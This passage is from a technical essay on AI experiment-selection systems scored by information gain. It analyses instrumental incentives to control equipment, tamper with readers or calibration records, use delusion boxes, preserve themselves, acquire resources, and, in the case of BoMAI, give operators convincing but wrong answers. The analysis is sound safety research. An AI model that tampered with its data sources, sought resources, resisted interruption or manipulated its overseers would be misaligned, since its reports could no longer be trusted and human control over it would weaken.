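The proof assumes exact Bayesian updating. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), which applies the result to patients' risks, calls the martingale property an idealisation because estimated risks are not exact conditional probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives colonies a 50% chance of appearing, and raises its probability of bacteria to 95% if they do but lowers it only to 20% if they don't. The average is 57.5%, so each plate can be expected to raise the probability of bacteria by 7.5 points at the first step. The entropy score still doesn't reward a move towards bacteria in particular, but the staff can no longer assume that the expected change from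 a plate is zero. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a check for language models that needs no answer key. It fits a line relating each change in belief to the prior belief. For a Bayesian the expected slope is zero, and the paper uses departures from zero to measure how entrenched a model's beliefs are.

The proof also assumes that the experiment cannot change whether the hypothesis is true. That holds for a question about what killed a past culture. But suppose the staff ask whether flask 12 contains bacteria now, the probability is 50%, and the available actions include adding some. Adding them raises the probability to 100% and cuts the entropy by one bit, which is more than a plate can be expected to do. Sterilising the flask would score just as well. The selector's objective favours neither answer, but it favours a flask in a known state over one in doubt, and that is a preference about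 the world. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since it could do well by making the world more predictable. As with the die, the remedy is to ask about something that the experiments cannot change.

### The path from choice to score

Even with a fixed question, the selector's choice depends on the equipment. Suppose a plate has to stay warm overnight and the incubator visibly fails one night in ten. A plate from a failed incubator gives no information, so the expected gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48. If the list also includes a plate in an incubator with a backup battery, that option keeps the full 0.53 bits and the selector chooses it, although nobody gave it a preference for working incubators.

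A causal influence diagram shows where this comes from. It contains a decision, a score, and arrows from causes to effects:

choice of test → apparatus → data → posterior → score

hidden cause → data

"Apparatus" covers the instruments, the samples, the power supply and the technician who carries out the order. The posterior also depends on the prior and on which test the selector chose, but those arrows don't affect the argument.

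*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to find the variables that a decision-maker has reason to influence. It compares the expected score of an optimal choice with the score that choice would get if a variable X behaved as it would have under some other choice, while the optimal choice kept all its other effects. If the two scores differ for every optimal policy, the decision-maker has an instrumental control incentive on X. In the laboratory, the battery option scores 0.53. The same plate would score 0.48 if the incubator behaved as it would have without the battery, so the selector has a control incentive on the incubator.

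Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. The table applies this criterion to a one-step selector.

| Variable | Can the choice affect it? | Can it affect the score? | Control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparatus, including staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posterior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
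| What killed the culture | No | Yes | No |
| A grant paid for ordering plates | Yes | No | No |

With a longer horizon, the grant could carry an incentive too.

The row for the hidden cause shows that the indifference defenders attribute to the selector is narrower than it looks. Suppose a different test produces colonies with probability 0.8 under bacteria and never under acid. Colonies settle the question and gain 1 bit, while a clear plate leaves the probability of bacteria at one in six and gains only 0.35 bits. The average gain is therefore 0.87 bits if the cause is bacteria and 0.35 if it is acid, so the selector scores higher on average if bacteria killed the culture. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the hidden cause has value of control, meaning that the score would rise if the decision-maker could set it. The selector can't set the cause because the culture is already dead, and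 this lack of access protects the world here much more than any lack of preference does.

A defender can correctly reply that wanting a working incubator is not a goal in Bengio and colleagues' sense, which requires preferring one outcome to another with all else equal. If we hold the final belief state fixed, the incubator doesn't affect the score. But the reasons to keep running and gather resources, which Bengio and colleagues fear in agents, are also instrumental.

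The diagram cannot show how serious any of this is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion depends only on the structure of the arrows, which must be known first, so it doesn't compare the strength of incentives. In the laboratory, the battery is worth only 0.05 bits, and the selector can never gain more than 1 bit in total. But if the score doesn't penalize the means, the selector would pursue even that 0.05 bits by using a battery from another laboratory's freezer. The criterion also ignores side effects, so the selector may still affect a variable on which it has no incentive.

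### Can a predicted score break the path?

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for each click. Since the posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence the clicks, the program has an incentive to manipulate opinions. It might stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. Designers can remove this incentive by instead rewarding the program for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward.

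The standard selector computes its score from the predictor before the experiment starts, so its choice can't affect the score through a real incubator. The selector therefore seems to have this remedy already, but the predictor includes a simulated incubator, and the battery option still scores higher, at 0.53 to 0.48. If the predictor is accurate, the selector makes the same choices as one that directly seeks a working incubator. The remedy works for the recommender because the recommender's model leaves out the effect of posts on opinions. A predictor that left out the effect of equipment on results would be little use for choosing experiments.

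### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

Theorists have studied the same objective in its most general form, starting from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) replaced the reward with the aim of exploring the whole world optimally, so the agent needs no teacher to hand out rewards.

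In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask how such an agent would behave if it could deceive itself. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can send the box any program, which the box uses to rewrite each observation before the agent receives it. They compare four agents that differ in what they value and how far ahead they look.

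An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step. It does so once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it would otherwise expect. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent whose goal depends on its observations programs the box to display success when that is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction makes the box output something monotonous.

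The knowledge-seeker's score is the total prior probability of the environments its observations rule out. Observations that it wrote itself rule out nothing about the world behind the box, so the agent has no reason to keep using the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013), Orseau said that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there. He suspected, but was not sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial objective with this property.

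This is good evidence that information gain resists one familiar failure of reward-seeking, but the argument makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent's history includes the programs it sent to the box. An agent that forgot them could mistake its own fabrications for new information. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he and Ring had studied environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and that the agent generally has difficulty noticing the changes. Ring and Orseau also argue only informally for most of their claims. For the knowledge-seeker, they argue directly only about a version that plans with full knowledge of the environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

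Their environments are also deterministic. In a random world the 2011 agent falls into the noisy-television trap, because seeking entropy in the observations is the same as seeking information about the environment only when there is no randomness (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore uses expected information gain instead. In a small grid in *AIXIjs* (2017), two entropy-seeking agents stop exploring to watch a noisy tile, while the information-seeking agent ignores it.

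Critics can draw the opposite lesson from the delusion box. The knowledge-seeker refuses the box because it needs a working channel to the real world. Ring and Orseau write that the other three agents care only about "some inner value", while the knowledge-seeker is interested in every part of its environment. When Ring and Orseau let the environment modify the agent's code, the knowledge-seeker tries to survive, because a damaged agent could no longer choose its actions intelligently. The reward-seeker can become a pure survival machine, but the knowledge-seeker doesn't, because staying intact is not enough to learn anything.

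Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent likewise avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because an agent in a trap stops learning. It would have no such reason to avoid a disaster that hurt only other people and left plenty to observe.

### Exploring enough to learn everything

Cohen and colleagues show that thorough exploration can also destroy the agent doing it. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose behaviour in any computable environment eventually becomes as good as possible from wherever they then are. If the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 any event you can name will either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so limited that it can no longer get itself destroyed.

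The proof relies on a lemma called "Try Everything". If an agent stops trying some course of action, there is a computable environment, consistent with everything it has seen, in which one more attempt would have brought maximum reward forever. An agent that must succeed in every such environment therefore has to keep trying. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that is below 1% after 500 attempts.

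Two of the agents they discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore by maximising expected information gain, as knowledge-seekers do. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq as distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness.

The theorem doesn't cover the laboratory's selector, which has two hypotheses and a short list of tests and isn't guaranteed to succeed in all computable worlds. But it does suggest that the breadth of the question matters. Finding out what killed a culture never requires trying everything, whereas a system told to learn how the whole world works would have reason to try a great deal. AIXI may stop exploring when further exploration isn't worth the risk to its reward, but a system scored only on information has no such reward to protect.

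Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, who may be human. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and no longer needs one. In complex environments, the researchers prefer this to a mentor who only vetoes bad actions, since people may avoid dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. By the same reasoning, a laboratory may be safer if its staff write the list of tests than if they approve tests that a program invented.

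### Predicted gain, measured change and being right

People who discuss epistemic objectives often conflate three scores. The first, Lindley's measure, is how much information the present predictor expects to gain from an experiment. The second is how much its beliefs actually change, measured for example by the drop in entropy. The third is accuracy, for example the increase in the log probability it gives the true hypothesis, calculated once the staff have established which one that is.

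With an accurate model and honest data, these agree on average. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) describes how data generated by the true hypothesis raise the expected belief in it. For example, if bacteria are the cause, one plate raises their probability from 50% to 82% on average. This is consistent with the indifference proof, which averages over both possible causes.

The scores diverge when somebody corrupts the data. Suppose a device makes the plate reader report colonies regardless of what is on the plate. The laboratory initially gives each of two possible causes a 50% probability, then runs two plates. The figures are in bits, averaged equally over the two causes.

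| Score | Honest reader | Rigged reader, predictor not told | Rigged reader, predictor told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain predicted beforehand | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Measured drop in entropy | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Being right | 0.74 | −2.19 | 0 |

Two false reports of colonies raise the predictor's probability for bacteria to 98.8%. The measured drop in entropy rises because the false reports never conflict, as honest ones sometimes do. Accuracy falls sharply, because half the time the cause is acid and the predictor has become almost certain of the wrong answer. The predicted gain stays the same if the predictor doesn't know about the device, and falls to zero if it does, because it then expects to learn nothing.

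Measured change is therefore the score that rewards this kind of tampering. Adding up the divergences between successive beliefs is worse still. If the device alternated between "colonies" and "clear", each pair of false reports would add 1.27 bits to the score, and this could continue indefinitely. Rewarding movement in beliefs can be reasonable, however. *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference* (2026) mentions economists who maximise "suspense", the expected variance of the next belief. By that measure the plate scores 0.16 and a look at the flask 0.01, so the better test still scores higher. The problem arises when a system is rewarded for movement after the event, whatever caused it.

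A selector that looks ahead would choose the rigged reader only if its forecast accounted for the rigging but its belief update did not. A scaffold could cause this mismatch by passing the word "colonies" to the predictor without recording who had altered the reader. If one predictor makes both the forecast and the update from the full record, the rigged option scores zero, for the same reason that Ring and Orseau's agent ignores the box. A system trained by reinforcement on measured change does not need to look ahead. If a fault rigged the reader, training would strengthen whatever behaviour had preceded the fault.

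The other two scores can also be manipulated. Forged calibration records could cause a later predictor to treat a plate as right 99% of the time, which would raise the plate's predicted gain from 0.53 to 0.92. A selector that evaluates the forgery with its pre-forgery predictor gains nothing from it, but a system rewarded for the gain its latest predictor reports would benefit. The score for being right depends on a later test that establishes the true cause, so a system could raise that score by corrupting the test. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours computing utility from the agent's model of the environment, but acknowledges that this requires an accurate model. In its example, an agent mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while drying its hair.

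### Placing the system outside the modelled world

A system that designs experiments might tamper with its sources of information. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose that designers exclude tampering from the scope of the experiment and have the predictor treat the system's own computations as external to the hypothetical world it reasons about. They expect this to keep the system from forming plans that alter its code or environment in unintended ways.

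The repair should work for the code if the predictor reasons as instructed. In the diagram, no arrow leads from the apparatus to the program that computes the posterior and the score. The predictor therefore assumes that the computation will continue regardless, so the selector has nothing to gain by altering that program, guarding its server or copying itself elsewhere. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker had a reason to survive only after they placed its code inside the environment, and the repair reverses that step.

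It does nothing about the incubator. The instruments, samples and staff must stay in the predictor's world model because it can't forecast results without them, so the battery option still scores 0.53 against 0.48. For these variables, the designers' only protection is to exclude tampering, which requires knowing what counts as tampering. Rigging a reader and making it more sensitive both change the readings, and the predictor can distinguish the bad change from the good one only if it models how readers work.

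If the designers treat the plate reader as part of the system's computation and place it outside the world too, the predictor takes every reading as genuine. The selector then has no reason to rig the reader or to avoid damaging it. A test that overheats the reader's camera would keep its full score, and false readings would enter the belief state as they do in the middle column of the table. Orseau told Muehlhauser that separating the agent from the environment is fairly safe as long as nothing can damage or alter the "brain". He added that source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain, and that future systems will probably face a huge number of attempts at tampering. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents AIXI as a good model of agents that are separate from their environment.

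The assumption can also conflict with the data. Suppose the program's server and the incubators share an electrical circuit, and the predictor has learned that overloading the circuit shuts everything down. A selector that assumes its computation runs elsewhere might order a second incubator, which would overload the circuit and cut the selector's own power. That error would hurt nobody, and it is the better one for people worried about self-preservation, but it would end the experiment. Bengio and colleagues warn that if a hypothetical contradicts the training data outright, the conditional probability is undefined and the training objective no longer determines an answer.

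Under the Scientist AI proposal, a second instance of the AI would therefore assess the consequences of revealing the first one's answer and serve as a guardrail against dangerous experiments. The second instance can't make the same assumption, because predicting what an order will do to the laboratory requires modeling the world in which the program exists and people carry out what it proposes.

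## Choosing only one step ahead

The standard selector counts only the next experiment, so a choice that helps only later experiments scores zero. Better equipment, more money and continued operation help mainly with later experiments, so one-step scoring does not directly favor them.

Suppose the laboratory has two days left to find out what killed its cultures, and can do one thing a day. It can run a plate or install a better reader that makes later plates right 99% of the time. It can also send a sample to an outside laboratory, whose test is right 92% of the time but uses up the whole budget, ending the project.

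| Choice on the first day | Expected gain that day | Best expected total over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Run a plate | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Install the better reader | 0 | 0.92 |
| Pay for the outside test | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The one-step selector pays for the outside test to gain an extra 0.07 bits, even though the test ends the campaign. A planner that looks two days ahead installs the reader and ranks the outside test last because nothing can follow it.

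A selector that looks only one experiment ahead still has reason to protect that experiment from interruption. It scores the incubator with the backup battery above the ordinary one, because tonight's plate has to stay warm. Only the reasons that come from later experiments are gone. A step is one experiment, however long it takes. If a single test takes a year, the selector favours the version least likely to be interrupted during that year by a power cut or by staff changing their minds.

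### The two coins

Looking only one step ahead can also make a selector choose experiments poorly. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and covers them, and the task is to determine whether they show different faces. The selector can look at the left coin, look at the right coin, or use a device that reports "same" or "different" and is right 60% of the time.

The right coin is equally likely to match the left coin whichever face the left coin shows, so looking at one coin leaves the answer at 50% and gains exactly 0 bits. Using the device moves the belief to 60/40 and gains 0.03 bits, so the one-step selector uses the device. Looking at a single coin would still gain nothing after that, so the selector keeps using the device and never looks at a coin. It needs 37 comparisons on average to become more than 95% sure. A two-step planner looks at both coins, because together they give the full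 bit, while two comparisons would give only 0.06 bits.

Researchers have the same problem if they want to know whether two cultures died of the same cause but can examine only one flask at a time.

Stopping rules can make the problem worse. If each test carries a penalty of 0.05 bits, the one-step selector runs no tests, because its best option is worth only 0.03 bits. The planner runs two tests and gains 1 bit for a total penalty of 0.1 bits. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) calls such threshold rules myopic. The optimal rule stops only when the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. A selector that follows it has to estimate the value of the rest of its campaign, which the one-step rule does not require.

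Exact ties at zero also occur in less artificial problems. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) compared one-step and exhaustive design in four small simulated environments, three of them based on established benchmarks. In each, two theories of the environment made the same predictions for every first action, so no first action had any expected information gain. Exhaustive search over sequences of actions always found an experiment that separated the theories. The one-step rule succeeded reliably in two environments. In a maze, its success depended on the order in which the program listed tied actions. It always failed in a slot-machine game where the theories' predictions differed only after two different pulls in the right order.

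### Experiments that contain plans

If we add "look at both coins" to the list as a single candidate, it scores 1 bit, compared with 0.03 for the device, so the one-step selector chooses it under the same formula and rule. How far ahead the selector effectively looks therefore depends on how much a single experiment on its list can include.

The same change restores the incentive to acquire resources. "Install the better reader, then run a plate" scores 0.92 as a single item, higher than the outside test. "Apply for a grant, buy a sequencer and sequence every flask" might score higher still. Under the one-step rule, a grant that would pay for a later experiment added nothing to the score, but its value counts in full when it is a stage of the experiment being scored.

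A long protocol usually has branches, such as "run a plate; if colonies grow, try an antibiotic, and if not, measure the acidity". It assigns an action to each situation the technician may meet, so it is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) points out that optimising such a policy is equivalent to the usual stage-by-stage planning calculation. A one-step selector that chooses from a list of every twenty-stage protocol is therefore planning twenty steps ahead.

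Defenders of one-step selection can still point out that staff can read a written protocol before anyone starts it and strike out the grant application. With a planner that picks one test at a time, the plan behind today's choice may exist only in the program's search. But anyone who calls a selector myopic has to say what a single experiment may include, for example one sample, the existing instruments and one working day.

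### When one step is nearly enough

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, work out a condition under which greedy, one-step choice is nearly as good as planning. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected benefit of test e after the results ψ. The condition, adaptive submodularity, is

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. In other words, waiting never makes a test more valuable. One of their examples is placing sensors that may fail. Each new sensor covers less new ground when more sensors are already working.

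If this holds, and no test has a negative expected benefit, a greedy rule with k tests gets at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best possible policy with k tests. With twice as many tests, the greedy rule is guaranteed 86% of that value. Golovin and Krause show that without the condition, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value across all such problems.

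The coins break the condition because the right coin is worth 0 bits before anyone looks at the left one and 1 bit afterwards. Golovin and Krause call such effects synergies. Buying equipment also breaks the condition, since the new reader raises the value of a plate from 0.53 bits to 0.92.

Even ordinary plates don't meet this condition exactly. After two plates with colonies, a third is worth only 0.03 bits, but if it stays clear, the belief falls back to 90/10 and a fourth is worth 0.21 bits. On average, though, the value of repeated plates falls, because their errors are independent once the cause is fixed. The two coins lack that independence, because once we know that they differ, we can tell exactly what the right coin shows by looking at the left one.

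Golovin and Krause note that a well-chosen substitute for the real objective sometimes has diminishing returns even when the objective doesn't. For the coins, one could start with the four possible pairs of faces and score each test by the total probability of the pairs it rules out. The first look rules out half the probability and the second another quarter, while the device rules out nothing because it may be wrong. A one-step selector using this score looks at both coins. The drawback is that the score rewards learning the faces themselves, which answers a broader question than the staff asked.

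### What looking ahead gains

*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show how choosing only one step ahead can fail. Suppose you have to divide a line into three equal parts with two cuts. If you make each cut as if it were the last, you first cut the line in the middle, and then you can't get three equal parts. The paper's method, DAD, trains a neural network on simulated campaigns of experiments to maximise the information gained over the whole campaign. The trained network then takes the results so far and outputs the next experiment.

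They compared DAD with methods that optimise one experiment at a time and with a fixed set of experiments chosen in advance. In one task, the experimenter locates two hidden sources by measuring the strength of their combined signal at different points. In another, the experimenter asks questions such as "£90 today or £100 in a month?" to learn how a person values delayed rewards. In the third, the experimenter chooses when to count infections to estimate how fast a disease spreads. The table gives estimates of total information gain, with lower and upper bounds where the exact value cannot be computed.

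| Task | Experiments | DAD | One at a time | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources | 30 | 10.93–12.38 | 8.78–9.06 | 8.84–8.91 |
| Delayed rewards | 20 | 5.02–5.12 | 4.45–4.54 | 2.52 |
| Spread of a disease | 4 | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

DAD gained at least a fifth more information about the hidden sources than the one-step method did, and at least a tenth more about delayed rewards. For the disease, the difference was about the size of the statistical error.

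Looking ahead may not explain all of DAD's advantage. The one-step method did no better on the hidden sources than the fixed design, even though it can react to results. Foster and colleagues suggest that it suffered from poor approximations of the belief state, which DAD doesn't need to compute. They therefore ran a smaller test, with one source on a line and two measurements, where they could calculate the one-step optimum exactly. The one-step rule measures first at the centre of the line, where the source is most likely to be. DAD measures a little to the left and then searches to the right. Its first measurement is less informative than the one-step rule's, but its two measurements together are more informative, so at least some of the advantage comes from planning.

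Blau, Bonilla and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Sequential Experimental Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the selector with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On their version of the hidden-source task, it gained at least 11.73 in 30 experiments, against at least 10.97 for DAD and at most 7.80 for a one-step method. The upper bounds for the reinforcement-learning selector and DAD are almost the same, so it is uncertain which gained more. DAD trailed the one-step methods during the first few experiments and then overtook them, as expected of a policy that gives up early information for later information. The reinforcement-learning selector led throughout, and Blau and colleagues think better exploration during training may be the reason. They also found that training with a reward after every experiment worked better than training with a single reward at the end,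 which produced a selector that gained less than 10.

Later work has mostly improved the learned policies. *Step-DAD* (2025) keeps adjusting the network during the campaign and reports gaining more information than DAD. *JADAI* (2025) finds that its advantage over a rival method, CoDiff, disappears when it chooses experiments at random, and concludes that the advantage comes mainly from its policy for choosing them. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also maximises the information from the whole sequence, so its policy accounts for the long-term effects of each choice.

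The benefit can be much larger when the informative experiment lies at the end of a long path. Murjani and Patel built corridors in which two theories differ only about the far end. A search that looked even one step short of the end found nothing to distinguish them. In a corridor of eight rooms, five designed runs shifted the odds between the theories by a factor of about 1,000 on a logarithmic average, while five random runs shifted them by a factor of about 1.1. In their four original environments, however, designed experiments did no better than random exploration, because the paths were so short that random actions often found them.

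### Short-sighted rules and short-sighted training

DAD shows that a myopic choice rule is different from myopic training. When it runs, it passes the results so far through a network once and outputs the next experiment, without searching or comparing futures. But Foster and colleagues trained the network on the total information from whole campaigns, and it gives up information now for more later. Finding its horizon requires looking at how they trained it, because the code that chooses experiments doesn't reveal it.

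The opposite combination, a predictor with LawZero's myopic training and a selector that plans a whole campaign, is just as easy to build.

Training the predictor for long-term results can also undermine a one-step rule. Suppose developers adjust the predictor to increase the information that the system collects over a whole campaign. In the coin problem, training would then favour a predictor that falsely reports that the left coin bears on the question, because the one-step selector would look at the left coin first, and looking at the right coin would then answer the question. The selector's code would still compare single experiments, but the system would behave like a planner. To keep the predictor and selector short-sighted together, a developer therefore needs a one-step rule, a limit on what an experiment may contain, and training that rewards neither part for later results.

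### An agent with no ambitions outside its room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that plans many steps ahead but, in the limit, has no reason to seek power in the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the reward for the current episode only. If the operator decides to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step brings a reward of zero.

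Anything the operator does outside on BoMAI's advice happens too late to change that episode's rewards. The causal diagram therefore has no path from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximises, so BoMAI has no control incentive on anything outside. There is still a path through the operator, so BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues argue that a convincing but wrong answer isn't dangerous, because people can discover the error and try again, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against that answer.

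The diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI acts on a model it has learned. In one possible model, the reward is the number the operator types, and in another, it is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody outside might alter later. Both models fit the past equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory, but the second could give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and then arranging for the memory to be altered.

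To rule out such models, Cohen and colleagues give each one a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory it may use to simulate an episode and β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra memory cells cut a model's weight about a thousandfold. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs more memory if it tracks the effects of BoMAI's actions on the outside world during an episode. Under this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They have modest evidence for the assumption. Among the better game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

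The guarantee holds in the limit and gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the time before then. Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Like Mentee, it depends on a human mentor for exploration.

The room is BoMAI's greatest drawback for laboratory use. If the incubator is outside, a plate's result arrives in a later episode, whose rewards BoMAI ignores. It would then propose whichever test the operator found most convincing, not necessarily the most informative one. If the incubator is inside, BoMAI has a reason to influence it. The operator could instead reward each proposal for its predicted information gain before the door opens, but the standard selector uses the same score, and a plan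 to buy equipment could score highly. BoMAI's horizon limits its ambition because the episode ends before anything outside the room can affect the reward. This argument doesn't apply to the selector, because its single step includes an experiment in the outside world.

### The pressure to look further

A laboratory that plans only one step ahead misses results that longer planning would find, and its staff will notice when the selector keeps ordering weak comparisons. Theory also supports planning further ahead. *Action-BED* (2026) starts from Bayesian decision theory, in which a rational agent plans ahead assuming it will make the best use of what it learns. By that standard, the one-step rule is only an approximation that saves computing time.

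Once trained, a learned policy can choose experiments much faster than a one-step method. On the hidden-source task, DAD chose all 30 experiments in about 0.05 seconds, while the one-step method took two and a half hours. A designer can also extend the horizon of a reinforcement-learning selector by changing one number, the discount factor on later rewards. At 0, the selector considers only the next experiment. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) lists a discount factor of 0.9 for Blau and colleagues' method on another benchmark, which gives a reward ten experiments later 35% of the weight of an immediate one.

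The pressure is weaker where planning gains little, as in the disease task, so a laboratory can simulate its own campaigns before deciding how much planning to allow. Murjani and Patel's algorithm can also calculate the fewest steps needed to separate two given theories, if each is a finite model with a finite set of possible observations. For such problems, the staff could limit planning to two steps where two are enough.

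The staff can also keep the one-step rule and write the compound experiments themselves, putting "look at both coins" on the list and leaving out the grant application. People then do the long-range planning, but only as long as they write the list. If a program generates the protocols, the selector can choose among far more plans than anyone could read, and some may begin by acquiring equipment.

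## How strongly one choice among very many experiments selects

A selector that looks only one step ahead can still search a very long list of experiments. Suppose the laboratory's staff want a test broth that turns red if bacteria killed a culture and yellow if acid did. Each recipe contains twelve reagents, each at one of ten concentrations, so there are 10¹² recipes. The selector has to find the recipe with the highest expected information gain.

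### Forty bits in one step

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of how strongly such a choice selects. It depends on the share of options that are at least as good as the chosen one:

power = −log₂(options at least as good / all options)

A selection can be strong even if the selector has a short horizon. Choosing the better of two tests takes 1 bit, and choosing the best of 10¹² recipes takes 39.9 bits. A chess player who finds the best of about 30 legal moves makes a selection of about 5 bits, and would need about eight such moves to match the selector. The selector does it in one step and without a lasting goal, since the staff could delete the program as soon as it had printed the recipe.

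These are not bits of information about the dead cultures, of which even the best recipe can gain at most 1.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure mostly reflects the size of the space and ignores the number of trials. The measure also depends on how many recipes tie for best. If 1% of the recipes settled the question completely, choosing one of them would take only 6.6 bits. The number of trials does matter a great deal in practice, because at a millisecond per recipe the selector would need 32 years to score the whole list.

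### Keeping the best of n

A cheaper selector draws n recipes at random, scores only those and orders the best. Developers often use this method, called best-of-n, to improve the answers of language models. They measure how strongly it selects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recipes it picks and random draws, for which many papers give the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If no single option has a probability above δ, the true divergence is lower by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 1,000 draws from 10¹² equally likely recipes, the difference is at most two millionths of a nat, so the formula is almost exact.

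The formula fails when the draws repeat. In Beirami and colleagues' example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. For ten draws, the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69. The formula's value keeps growing with the number of draws, n, while the true divergence can never exceed log 2.

They also proved that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For 1,000 draws the limit is 99.9%, so searching the other recipes can hardly improve the win rate, though it can still find a recipe that wins by a larger margin.

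### The optimiser's curse

The selector ranks recipes by estimated gain, and the highest estimate is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first when its value is overestimated. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

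The best of 10¹² independent normal scores lies about 7.1 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the recipes' estimated gains average 0.20 bits with a standard deviation of 0.08, and half of the variance is estimation error. The winning recipe, the broth, then has an estimated gain of about 0.77 bits. On average half of its lead over the mean is error, so its real gain is about 0.48 bits. The selector would still order the broth instead of the plate test, which gains 0.53 bits, a figure the staff have checked many times.

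The error in the winner's score is about five times the standard deviation of the predictor's errors. Staff checking random recipes would find an overestimate that large about once in four million checks. The predictor could therefore pass every routine test and still be badly wrong about the recipe the selector chose.

Similar recipes have similar scores, so the list may behave like a much smaller number of independent options. Selection would still be strong, since the best of a million independent scores is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrects some figures in the original paper, confirms that the disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more.

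Smith and Winkler correct the estimates by treating them as evidence in a Bayesian calculation, which pulls each one towards the average, more strongly the less reliable it is. In the laboratory, this lowers the winner's score from 0.77 to 0.48, and the selector correctly orders the plate. Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a new version of this correction outperformed existing methods in simulations and at Meta. Expected information gain would need no such correction if it were calculated exactly from correct probabilities, but this is rarely possible.

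The correction also depends on knowing how the errors are distributed. Suppose a software fault gives one recipe in a billion a perfect score of 1 bit. The list then contains about a thousand faulty recipes, and the selector is certain to choose one. Shrinking all the scores by the same proportion wouldn't help, because the faulty recipes would still be at the top. Recalculating the finalists' scores with fresh simulations removes random error, but not a fault that every simulation shares.

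### Side effects

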